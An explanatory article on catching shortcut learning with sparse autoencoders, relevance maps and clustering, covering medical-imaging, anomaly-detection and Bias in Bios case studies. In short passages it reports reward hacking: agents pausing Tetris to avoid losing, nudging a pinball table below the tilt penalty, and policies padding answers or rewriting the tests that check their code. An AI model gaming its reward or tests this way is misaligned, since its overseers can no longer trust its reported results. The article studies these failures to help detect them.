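# Using Learned Feature Dictionaries to Catch Shortcut Learning Before Deployment

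## Shortcuts, reward hacking and feature dictionaries

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets answers right by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer. The standard medical example is a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that the network did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment, than on patients without one, who are untreated and in the most danger.

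A feature dictionary splits such a network's internal state into parts that a person can try to name. If one part represents "chest drain" and switching it off changes the diagnosis, an auditor has caught the problem before the network reaches a hospital. Some researchers hope to use the same tool to expose reward hacking, in which an AI system trained by trial and error earns its reward in a way nobody intended.

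### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

A cue is any property of the input that a model could use, such as the edge of the collapsed lung, the drain or the make of the scanner. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates shortcuts that exist in the world from those introduced when someone assembles a dataset. The drain is the first kind. Doctors put drains into people with collapsed lungs, so collecting more X-rays from the same hospitals won't remove the correlation. A photographer's signature that appears only on the pictures of waterbirds is the second kind, because it results from how the pictures happened to be collected.

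When a model reaches right answers through a shortcut, researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he couldn't see them.

Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, setting aside a random share of the data before training and measuring performance on it afterwards. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split puts the shortcut in both the training and test data. In the chest X-ray case, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The network's overall AUROC was 0.87. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without.

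Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example of the problem. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). No test on pictures from the same source can tell these rules apart. Distinguishing them requires pictures in which the cues conflict, and somebody must already have thought of a cue to make such pictures.

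### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each input, every layer of a network computes a list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers are rarely interpretable on their own. A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and it has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from input to input. A feature may or may not track a cue in the input.

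Most researchers learn their dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the big one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation x like this:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + ε

Here b is a constant vector (the bias), each v is a feature's direction, with length 1, each f is that feature's strength on this input, and ε is the remaining error. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and nearly all the strengths were zero on any given input.

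Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, give the standard recipe. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias of its own and replaces negative results with zero, which yields the strengths. A decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds everything up, which yields a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both to make this quantity small:

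loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes the use of features. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Training uses no labels or predefined features.

A toy case with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose an X-ray network has activations of only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features and a bias of (1, 1). On one X-ray the activation is (3.1, 1.4), and the encoder returns these strengths:

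| Feature | Direction | Strength on this X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Edge of the collapsed lung | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Pacemaker | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

The reconstruction is (1, 1) + 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3.0, 1.5), and the error term is (0.1, −0.1). The squared error is 0.02 and the strengths add up to 2.5, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.27. Leaving out the lung-edge feature would raise the loss to 0.37, so training favours keeping it. With λ = 1, though, the loss is 2.52 with the feature and 2.17 without it, so training favours dropping it. The lung edge is then still in the network's activation, but as part of the error term, where no one can label it. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the error terms made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations, which an auditor would miss even after reading every feature.

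Ablating a feature means setting it to zero or to its average and observing how the output changes. Suppose the network's last step computes twice the activation's first number plus the second number minus 5, and a score above zero means "collapsed lung". This X-ray scores 2.6. Setting the drain feature to zero and leaving the rest alone, including the error term, changes the activation to (1.1, 1.4) and the score to −1.4, which flips the diagnosis. Ablating the lung-edge feature instead only lowers the score to 2.1. The diagnosis for this image therefore depends on the drain.

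Whether a feature is set to zero or to its average can change the result. If the drain feature's average strength over all X-rays were 0.8, setting it to that value would give a score of 0.2, and the diagnosis would barely stay the same.

A low loss does not guarantee sensible features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, which would explain nothing. They also measure a subtler flaw called feature absorption. Because every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can reduce the total strength of its active features by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of a plain "mammal" feature. Similarly, a feature for "starts with S" might respond to 95% of the words that start with S and ignore an arbitrary 5%. A drain feature with the same flaw would be zero on some X-rays with drains.

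### Where labels come from, and how to estimate an effect

The features in the toy example came with names, but real features are unlabeled directions. The common way to name a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Marks and colleagues did this by hand for a language model, reading the passages that activated each feature most. They also looked at which tokens (words or pieces of words) became more or less likely when they ablated the feature. Language models can name features at scale. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a model reads activating passages, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the feature. The accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

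The inputs that activate a feature often differ in meaning from the outputs it promotes. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Among the features of the open language model Gemma 2 for which the study had reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two meanings differed for 70.7%. An earlier paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), argued that labels based only on top-activating inputs have serious drawbacks, and that combining input and output evidence gives more faithful ones. Someone looking for shortcuts can therefore use an input label to identify the cue a feature responds to, but not to tell what the model does with that cue.

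Ablation addresses that, but it takes a separate run of the model for every feature on every input, and a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of ablating a feature by multiplying the gradient, which is how fast the output changes per unit of the feature's strength, by the change in strength that the ablation would make. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all of a layer's features. In the toy case, the score rises by 2 per unit of drain strength and the ablation removes 2 units, so the estimate is −4, which matches the actual drop from 2.6 to −1.4.

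The gradient estimate is exact only because the toy score is linear. If the network instead converted its score into a probability with an S-shaped logistic curve, ablation would lower the probability from 0.93 to 0.20, a drop of 0.73. But the curve is nearly flat at 0.93, so the gradient there gives an estimated drop of only 0.26, and a feature that decides the case would look minor. Marks and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over ten points between the feature's original strength and zero, which gives an estimate of 0.75 in the toy case. They found that using a single gradient was accurate for most of their network but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

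### Representation and reliance

A model represents a cue if the cue can be read from its activations, and relies on it if changing the cue changes the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may well represent the applicant's gender, which matters only if changing the gender alone changes the model's score.

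Researchers usually test whether a model represents a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations using labelled examples of the concept. Neither a successful probe nor an active feature is evidence that the model relies on the concept. If the last step of the toy network were changed so that its score was just the second number minus 1, the drain feature would still have a strength of 2.0 and a probe would still find the drain easily, but ablating the feature would not change the score.

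Ablation comes closer to measuring reliance, but removing a direction from the activation is equivalent to removing the drain from the chest only if that direction represents the drain and nothing else.

Reliance also comes in degrees. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs mostly went together. On test images where the two agreed, its AUROC was 0.995. On images where they disagreed it was 0.226, far worse than guessing, because the network ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them. The researchers then rescaled the network's final scores, separately for images with and without drains, and retrained nothing. The AUROC on the disagreeing images rose to 0.73. Rescaling cannot add knowledge of the disease, so the network must have had it all along, drowned out by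 the drain. (The fix has costs. Someone must know whether each new patient has a drain, and the AUROC on the agreeing images also came down to 0.73.)

Models can also differ in how much they rely on a shortcut in the data. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for collapsed lung on top of MedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model. On the same public X-ray collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, the probe scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than theirs. Bad labels may partly explain the smaller gap, since three of the five images Pedersen's team inspected by eye had a drain despite a "no drain" label.

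### Worst-group accuracy and fully confounded labels

Once somebody has named a shortcut, there is a simple way to measure the damage. Sort the test examples into groups by label and shortcut, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. This is worst-group accuracy. With invented numbers for 1,000 X-rays:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Collapsed lung** | 98% of 450 | 40% of 50 |
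| **No collapsed lung** | 50% of 50 | 98% of 450 |

Average accuracy here is 92.7%, but worst-group accuracy is 40%. The average is high because the two groups in which the drain is misleading are small.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known test bed of this kind. The dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% in its worst group (combination of bird type and background). Training for the worst group's performance instead of the average, and stopping early, raised that figure to 86.0%. The method needs a background label for every training image. It also needs counterexamples to learn from, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on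 land.

When a training set has no examples in which the shortcut and the intended cue disagree, the labels are fully confounded, meaning that the shortcut predicts them as well as the intended cue does. Marks and colleagues set this up with short biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that uses gender and one that uses profession both get every training example right. Methods that give rare groups extra weight can't help, because the training set has no female professors or male nurses. The researchers could still measure the outcome afterwards on a balanced set that included both groups, but the information about which cue was intended had to come from outside the labels. One possible source is a person who reads feature descriptions and decides which features should not affect the decision.

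### Rewards in place of labels

In reinforcement learning there are no labels. The model being trained, called the policy, chooses an output or an action and receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded choices more likely. For chatbots the reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe the usual procedure. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which one a person would pick. The policy then trains to maximise

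average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the policy's outputs have drifted, and β sets how much drifting costs. For coding and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a suite of tests that a program has to pass.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost. Wang and colleagues list current forms, from padding answers because longer ones score better to rewriting the tests meant to check the code. They formally define a policy as hacking when training pushes it towards outputs that raise the measured reward but lower the reward the designers care about.

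Reward hacking resembles shortcut learning in that a hack satisfies the reward just as a shortcut satisfies the labels. Geirhos and colleagues treated reward hacking as the same problem with a reward function in place of a dataset. Fel and colleagues classify both as underspecification, meaning that the training objective does not specify how the model should solve the task. Researchers have to test whether a feature dictionary that exposes shortcuts in classifiers will also expose hacks in policies.

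## Case reports of shortcuts found in trained models

The most direct evidence that inspecting a model can catch a shortcut comes from cases where researchers found one that nobody had planted. These cases prove that a method can find a cue nobody suspected. They can't show how often a method misses shortcuts, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real model, and researchers rarely publish inspections that find nothing. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* tabulates examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language models and sensor networks, but it can only include shortcuts that somebody caught.

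Some of the cases show that a trained model relied on the cue, while others show only that the data contained it.

### The copyright tag and the aeroplane borders

The phrase "Clever Hans predictors" comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The study did not use a feature dictionary. It compared an early deep network with a Fisher vector model, a type of image classifier that deep networks have since replaced. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. On horses, the models had almost the same average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest), at 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the deep network, and neither score looked suspicious.

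The researchers then computed a relevance map for each picture, which gives every pixel a share of the model's output score. The calculation runs backwards from the output, with each unit dividing its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. For the deep network, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, but for the Fisher vector model it often fell on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and people had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing it.

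Nobody can look at thousands of maps with equal care, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search. They called the procedure spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid.
3. Link each map to its k most similar maps, where k is the logarithm of the number of pictures.
4. Write the links as a matrix W, put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the eigenvalues of D − W (in practice, of a rescaled version).
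5. Look for an eigengap, a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For four maps that form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. Joining the pairs with a weak link of weight 0.1 changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump is still obvious. When groups overlap heavily, the jump disappears, so the test can miss a shortcut that a model blends with legitimate evidence in most pictures.

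The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse maps jumped after the third and fourth. The four clusters corresponded to a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles and other features of show jumping. The same analysis found one cluster in the raw photographs, so clustering the pictures alone would not have exposed the tag. It also found one cluster in the deep network's maps.

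A relevance map is only a hypothesis about what the model uses, so the researchers tested it by editing the pictures. The Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse when they removed the tag from a horse picture, and it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car. These results are good evidence that the model relied on the tag, although the researchers had noticed it by eye before they ran the clustering.

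The deep network, which had looked like the sound model, provides the better example of discovery. Its relevance maps for aeroplanes split into clusters, and in one cluster the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For a plane in flight, this produced smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence of a plane. Manual inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had missed this. The researchers tried five other ways of making the pictures square, and each lowered the average aeroplane score, with random noise lowering it most. The network therefore used the border but did not mainly depend on it, and could still recognise planes without the bands.

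They also applied relevance maps to a network that had learned by reinforcement to play the Atari game Video Pinball at a better than human level. The maps assigned no relevance to the flippers. This was a useful clue, but the researchers had to watch the games the maps came from to understand what the network was doing. It nudged the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it, to steer the ball through a scoring switch again and again. This is reward hacking by the previous section's definition if the designers wanted normal pinball.

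### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns from normal examples and gives each new input a score for how unusual it is. Factories use such models to spot defective products. There are no class labels for a shortcut to predict, so one might expect them to be safe. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, found otherwise, using pictures in which people had already outlined the defects. They computed relevance maps for three kinds of detector and defined

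Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUROC as a percentage, and explanation accuracy is the similarity between the relevance map and the outlined defect. The highest score for each detector on photographs of manufactured goods was as follows (the explanation column is the difference of the other two):

| Detector | Product | Detection | Explanation | Clever Hans score |
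|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |

One bottle picture had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder (an ordinary one that compresses and rebuilds pictures) gave it a high anomaly score because of fine details around the rim. Kauffmann and colleagues trace such errors to the structure of the models more than to the data. For example, when pictures have many pixels, they are all about equally far apart, and a kernel density estimator then does little more than measure the distance from the average picture. The stripes in a plank of wood also differ from the average, and they affect the score far more than the small holes that are the real defect.

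This score is useful because people can apply it without identifying the shortcut, as long as they know where the defects are. But it needs an outline of every defect, and a low match can also mean that the relevance map describes a sound model poorly.

Four years later, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) reported a stronger test in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They studied a simple detector that compares each new picture with similar training pictures pixel by pixel. Relevance maps broken down by spatial frequency indicated that part of its score came from very fine detail in the background. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out fine detail, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every picture at the input brought performance back to about its original level. Changing the suspected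 cue changed the output, so the detector relied on it.

### Foundation models

The same 2024 preprint covers foundation models, general-purpose networks that other people build on. A shortcut in a foundation model can pass into every classifier that uses its activations.

These networks often have no class prediction to explain, so the researchers explained similarity instead. Their method takes two pictures that the network represents as similar and divides the similarity score among pairs of patches, one from each picture. PubMedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model, represented two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had writing on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. Yet on test images from a mixed collection gathered during the pandemic, it gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 images without COVID-19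 (40%). I strongly suspect that the classifier relied on the annotations, which would explain the false alarms, although the collections also differed in other ways.

The evidence is firmer in the case of the garbage trucks. CLIP, the general model that PubMedCLIP is based on, matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put that kind of logo on every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. Removing these channels is similar to ablating a feature from a dictionary. The logo barely affected two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

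All the foundation models tested matched pictures of people holding fish by the people rather than the fish. On a rebalanced test set of fish pictures that all contained people, the accuracy of the classifier built on Barlow Twins dropped from 83.1% to 75.6%, while that of an ordinary supervised network dropped by only two points. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which rewards a network for matching two random crops of the same picture, because a person in the middle of the frame is easy to match.

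### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

Sometimes a shortcut comes to light without any look inside the model. The Pitt corpus is a collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a drawing of a kitchen scene. It is the largest public resource for detecting the disease from speech, and hundreds of papers cite it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, fine-tuned a speech model on it and got 97.2% accuracy, when about 80% is normal on comparable recordings. That made them suspicious. They cut out all the speech, joined the silences together and trained the model again:

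| Recordings | Accuracy on full recordings | Accuracy on silences only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, after noise removal | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin recordings of the same task | 81.0% | 57.3% |

The model did slightly better without the patients' voices, probably because the background noise differed between the recordings of patients and those of healthy people.

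These results show that the data contained a shortcut, but not that a model trained on the full recordings would use it, because each figure comes from a new model trained on the altered audio. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by training a model on only the participants' speech and testing it on the interviewers' speech. The model correctly identified whether the person being interviewed had Alzheimer's 83.1% of the time. The interviewers did not have the disease, so the model must have used something in the recording other than the speaker's symptoms. Interviewers may talk differently to patients, which could explain the 64.1% accuracy that the same experiment gave in Mandarin, but is unlikely to explain why the first figure is 19 points higher.

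An implausibly good score and a test that cut out the suspect part of the input were enough to find this shortcut without an interpretability tool. An auditor with a comparison dataset should probably try this approach first, though it only works when the suspect part can be cut out.

### A dictionary as a survey of the data

*ConceptScope* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder for discovery. Choi and Lim trained it on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had a language model describe each feature. They call the features concepts and sort them into three types for each class. Target concepts, such as a turtle's shell, make the object recognisable. Context concepts are everything else that appears with it. Bias concepts are the context concepts that appear unusually strongly.

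The sorting does not use the written descriptions. It uses the feature's activation on each patch of the picture to mark out a region, and then asks how well CLIP matches the picture to the class name with and without that region:

necessity = average of (match for the whole picture ÷ match with the region removed)

sufficiency = average of (match for the region alone ÷ match for the whole picture)

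The alignment score is the mean of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a sea turtle has a match of 0.30. The match is 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, so the shell's alignment is (1.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.2. The match is 0.28 without the beach and 0.15 with only the beach, so the beach's alignment is about 0.79. A concept counts as a target if its alignment exceeds the class average by a set number of standard deviations. A remaining concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

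I see two weaknesses in this rule. It uses CLIP to determine what is essential to a class, and CLIP has shortcuts of its own, as the garbage truck example showed. If CLIP relied heavily on beaches to recognise turtles, the beach would score as a target and would not be listed as a bias. The threshold for a bias is also relative to the other concepts in the same class, so some concept will nearly always exceed it, even in a clean dataset. A background that is equally common in every class could qualify, although it would be useless as a shortcut.

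Around 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Mannequins often appear with necklaces, and bridegrooms appear disproportionately in East Asian settings. In the scene dataset SUN397, ice rinks are associated with New York City. The average class had 2.45 bias concepts.

Choi and Lim tested the method mainly on datasets with known biases, checking whether the ten pictures that most strongly activated a suspected bias concept contained the annotated cue. On Waterbirds, the bird-and-background dataset from the previous section, all of them did, but two older methods matched that result. On the harder NICO++ benchmark, 73–74% of the pictures contained the cue, compared with 60–67% for the best competing method. The new biases have no annotations to score against, and the main evidence for them is sets of example pictures with and without the concept.

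None of this shows that a classifier relies on beaches. ConceptScope audits data, since its dictionary describes CLIP's activations rather than those of a classifier that somebody plans to deploy. ConceptScope also tested 34 ready-made classifiers on ImageNet's test pictures, grouped by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual for the class. When the target concepts were strong, accuracy was higher if the bias concepts were strong too. Classifiers that rely on the bias concepts would produce this result, but it could also arise if turtles photographed underwater were simply blurrier and harder to recognise. Telling these explanations apart requires an intervention, such as replacing the beach while leaving the turtle alone, or ablating a beach feature in the classifier itself.

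### Searching the classifier itself

More recent searches start from the classifier. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) reports finding and reducing both artificial and naturally occurring shortcuts across four medical datasets, in older image networks and in vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete procedure for finding and reducing shortcuts in transformers. The procedure requires class labels but no shortcut labels, and it uses clustering instead of a dictionary.

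The method averages the last layer's activations over each picture and sorts the pictures into two clusters. It then takes the 20 most typical pictures in each cluster and picks the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster. One model captions these patches and a language model summarises the captions, so a person can read what sets the cluster apart. A formula can also choose the suspect cluster automatically. It favours a cluster that consists mostly of one class, where the classifier is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the few pictures from the other class. Those few pictures expose the shortcut because they have the cue without the label. If the cue and the label were fully confounded, there would be no such pictures, and this part of the formula would not help.

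Finally, the method deletes any patch that resembles the suspect ones and retrains the classifier's last layer on what is left.

The main experiments tested three shortcuts. One, letters on knee X-rays, was planted. Another was partly natural, because coloured bandages really do appear next to harmless skin lesions, but the researchers also pasted some next to malignant ones. Only the third was wholly natural. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, which another team had reported in 2023. Kuhn and colleagues trained a transformer to tell cartons from storage chests, and it classified only 69.0% of chests correctly when they added the watermark. Deleting the suspect patches raised this to 75.0% without retraining, and retraining the last layer raised it to 87.0%. The classifier clearly relied on the watermark, but the result is weaker evidence that the method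 can discover shortcuts, because the researchers knew beforehand what it ought to find.

They also asked 50 people to identify the shortcut from language-model summaries, without seeing any pictures. People were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected from guessing. But the researchers had checked that the options included a correct answer, and every summary came from a cluster that contained a shortcut. An auditor examining an unknown model has neither assurance. The procedure always makes two clusters and flags one, so the auditor also has to be able to conclude from the summary that nothing is wrong.

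On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces on which researchers usually study gender as the shortcut, the method unexpectedly picked out patches showing shirt collars, neckties, jewellery and the colour of clothes. Kuhn and colleagues confirmed from CelebA's own labels that several of these cues correlate with the classes, but this doesn't show how much the classifier used them. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was already above 90%, so any harm from the known shortcut was small. They also found, as other researchers had on this dataset, that when one shortcut was removed, the classifier relied on another. An auditor who removes a cue therefore has to run the whole search again on the repaired model.

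## A controlled test on a text classifier with fully confounded labels

Kuhn and colleagues' search on image classifiers used exceptions, the few pictures that had the shortcut without the label. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues tried a feature dictionary on training data with no exceptions, only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They used a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to try to make a classifier trained on these biographies ignore gender, without ever training it on a female professor or a male nurse. Because they planted the shortcut themselves, they could measure how much of it SHIFT removed, which is impossible in a case report.

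### The biographies and the classifier

The texts come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations by searching a web crawl for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. A classifier has to predict the job from everything after that first sentence. The biographies are typically in the third person, so the pronouns reveal the subject's gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Many occupations are mostly male or mostly female, which makes gender a useful shortcut. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and a classifier that used only which words appeared in the text recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones.

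Marks and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which gender matches profession in every training example. They scored the resulting classifier on a balanced set that SHIFT never uses, with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession.

The classifier uses Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. For each biography, it averages the activations of the second-to-last layer (layer 4, counting from 0) over all tokens and applies a logistic regression to the average. Training fitted only the logistic regression and left the language model unchanged. The classifier is therefore a linear probe, which serves here as the object of the audit rather than as an auditing tool.

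On the balanced set, the classifier got 61.9% of professions right. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female". Those two numbers are enough to work out how it did on each kind of biography. Call male professors and female nurses the matched groups, since they fit the training pattern, and call the others mismatched. On a matched biography, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. On a mismatched one, it is wrong about gender. With four groups of equal size, and everything in percentages, this gives

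accuracy on matched groups = profession + gender − 50

accuracy on mismatched groups = profession − gender + 50

The original classifier was 99.3% accurate on matched biographies (male professors and female nurses) but only 24.5% accurate on female professors and male nurses, much worse than random guessing. An ordinary held-out test would have contained only matched biographies, so the classifier would have looked nearly perfect.

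### The four steps of SHIFT

SHIFT first ranks features by how much they affect the classifier's loss, which is −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. If ablating a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of about 0.4. Marks and colleagues had roughly half a million features in dictionaries for 16 places in the network, so they estimated the effects from averaged gradients. One feature can be active on several tokens of a biography, so they added up its estimated effects within each biography and then averaged over biographies. A cutoff of 0.1 left 67 features.

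A person then decides whether each of those features is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues labelled them by hand as described earlier, using passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they kept it. Many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

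The third step sets those 55 features to zero on every input. The optional fourth step refits the logistic regression on the same male professors and female nurses, with those features still set to zero.

None of the steps needs a new labelled biography. The only new information comes from the person reading the features.

### What each comparison isolates

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Two of these are "skylines", which use the balanced set to choose what to ablate and so have information that SHIFT lacks. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the true profession labels. All figures are accuracies in percent on balanced data:

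| Method | Profession (higher is better) | Gender (50 is ideal) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

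SHIFT with retraining has essentially the same average accuracy as the oracle, and its worst-group accuracy is 2.9 points below the oracle's. By the formulas above, it is 95.1% accurate on matched biographies and 91.1% accurate on mismatched ones, so it still depends slightly on gender.

In the random row, removing 55 arbitrary features did nothing, so the gain doesn't come from ablation as such. This is a weak control, though, because only a small share of the half a million features are active on any given text, so a random 55 will mostly be inactive anyway.

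Concept bottleneck probing tests whether a person could get the same result by listing concepts that *are* relevant. The researchers picked 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and turned each into a direction in the model's activations. They then measured each biography's similarity to those 20 directions and trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. This requires some knowledge of what nurses and professors do, but no feature dictionary and no suspicion about gender. It raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 67.7%, so choosing 20 sensible keywords was enough to get a good part of the improvement.

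The feature skyline is meant to isolate the human judgement by ablating the 55 features that matter most for gender accuracy on the balanced set. Both methods scored 88.5%, and Marks and colleagues conclude that people chose about as well as possible. But both methods chose from the same 67 features, and any two selections of 55 out of 67 share at least 43, so the results were bound to be similar. The comparison gives little evidence about whether people would choose well from a longer and more varied list.

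The skyline's worst-group figure also looks wrong. With equal groups, its profession and gender accuracies imply an average of 84.2% on the two mismatched groups. If one of them were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. The 62.9% can't belong to a matched group either. Perhaps the figures came from different samples. SHIFT's 13-point lead over the skyline in that column is therefore weak evidence that it does better on the worst group.

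The neuron skyline shows how much the dictionary itself contributes. It ablates 55 neurons, meaning individual numbers in the activations. Although it uses the balanced set to choose them, it reached only 41.5% accuracy in the worst group, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also carried information about profession. Ablating equal numbers of features and neurons somewhat favours the dictionary. In the same paper's grammar experiments, about 100 features explained most of Pythia's behaviour, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it, so 55 neurons may be too few.

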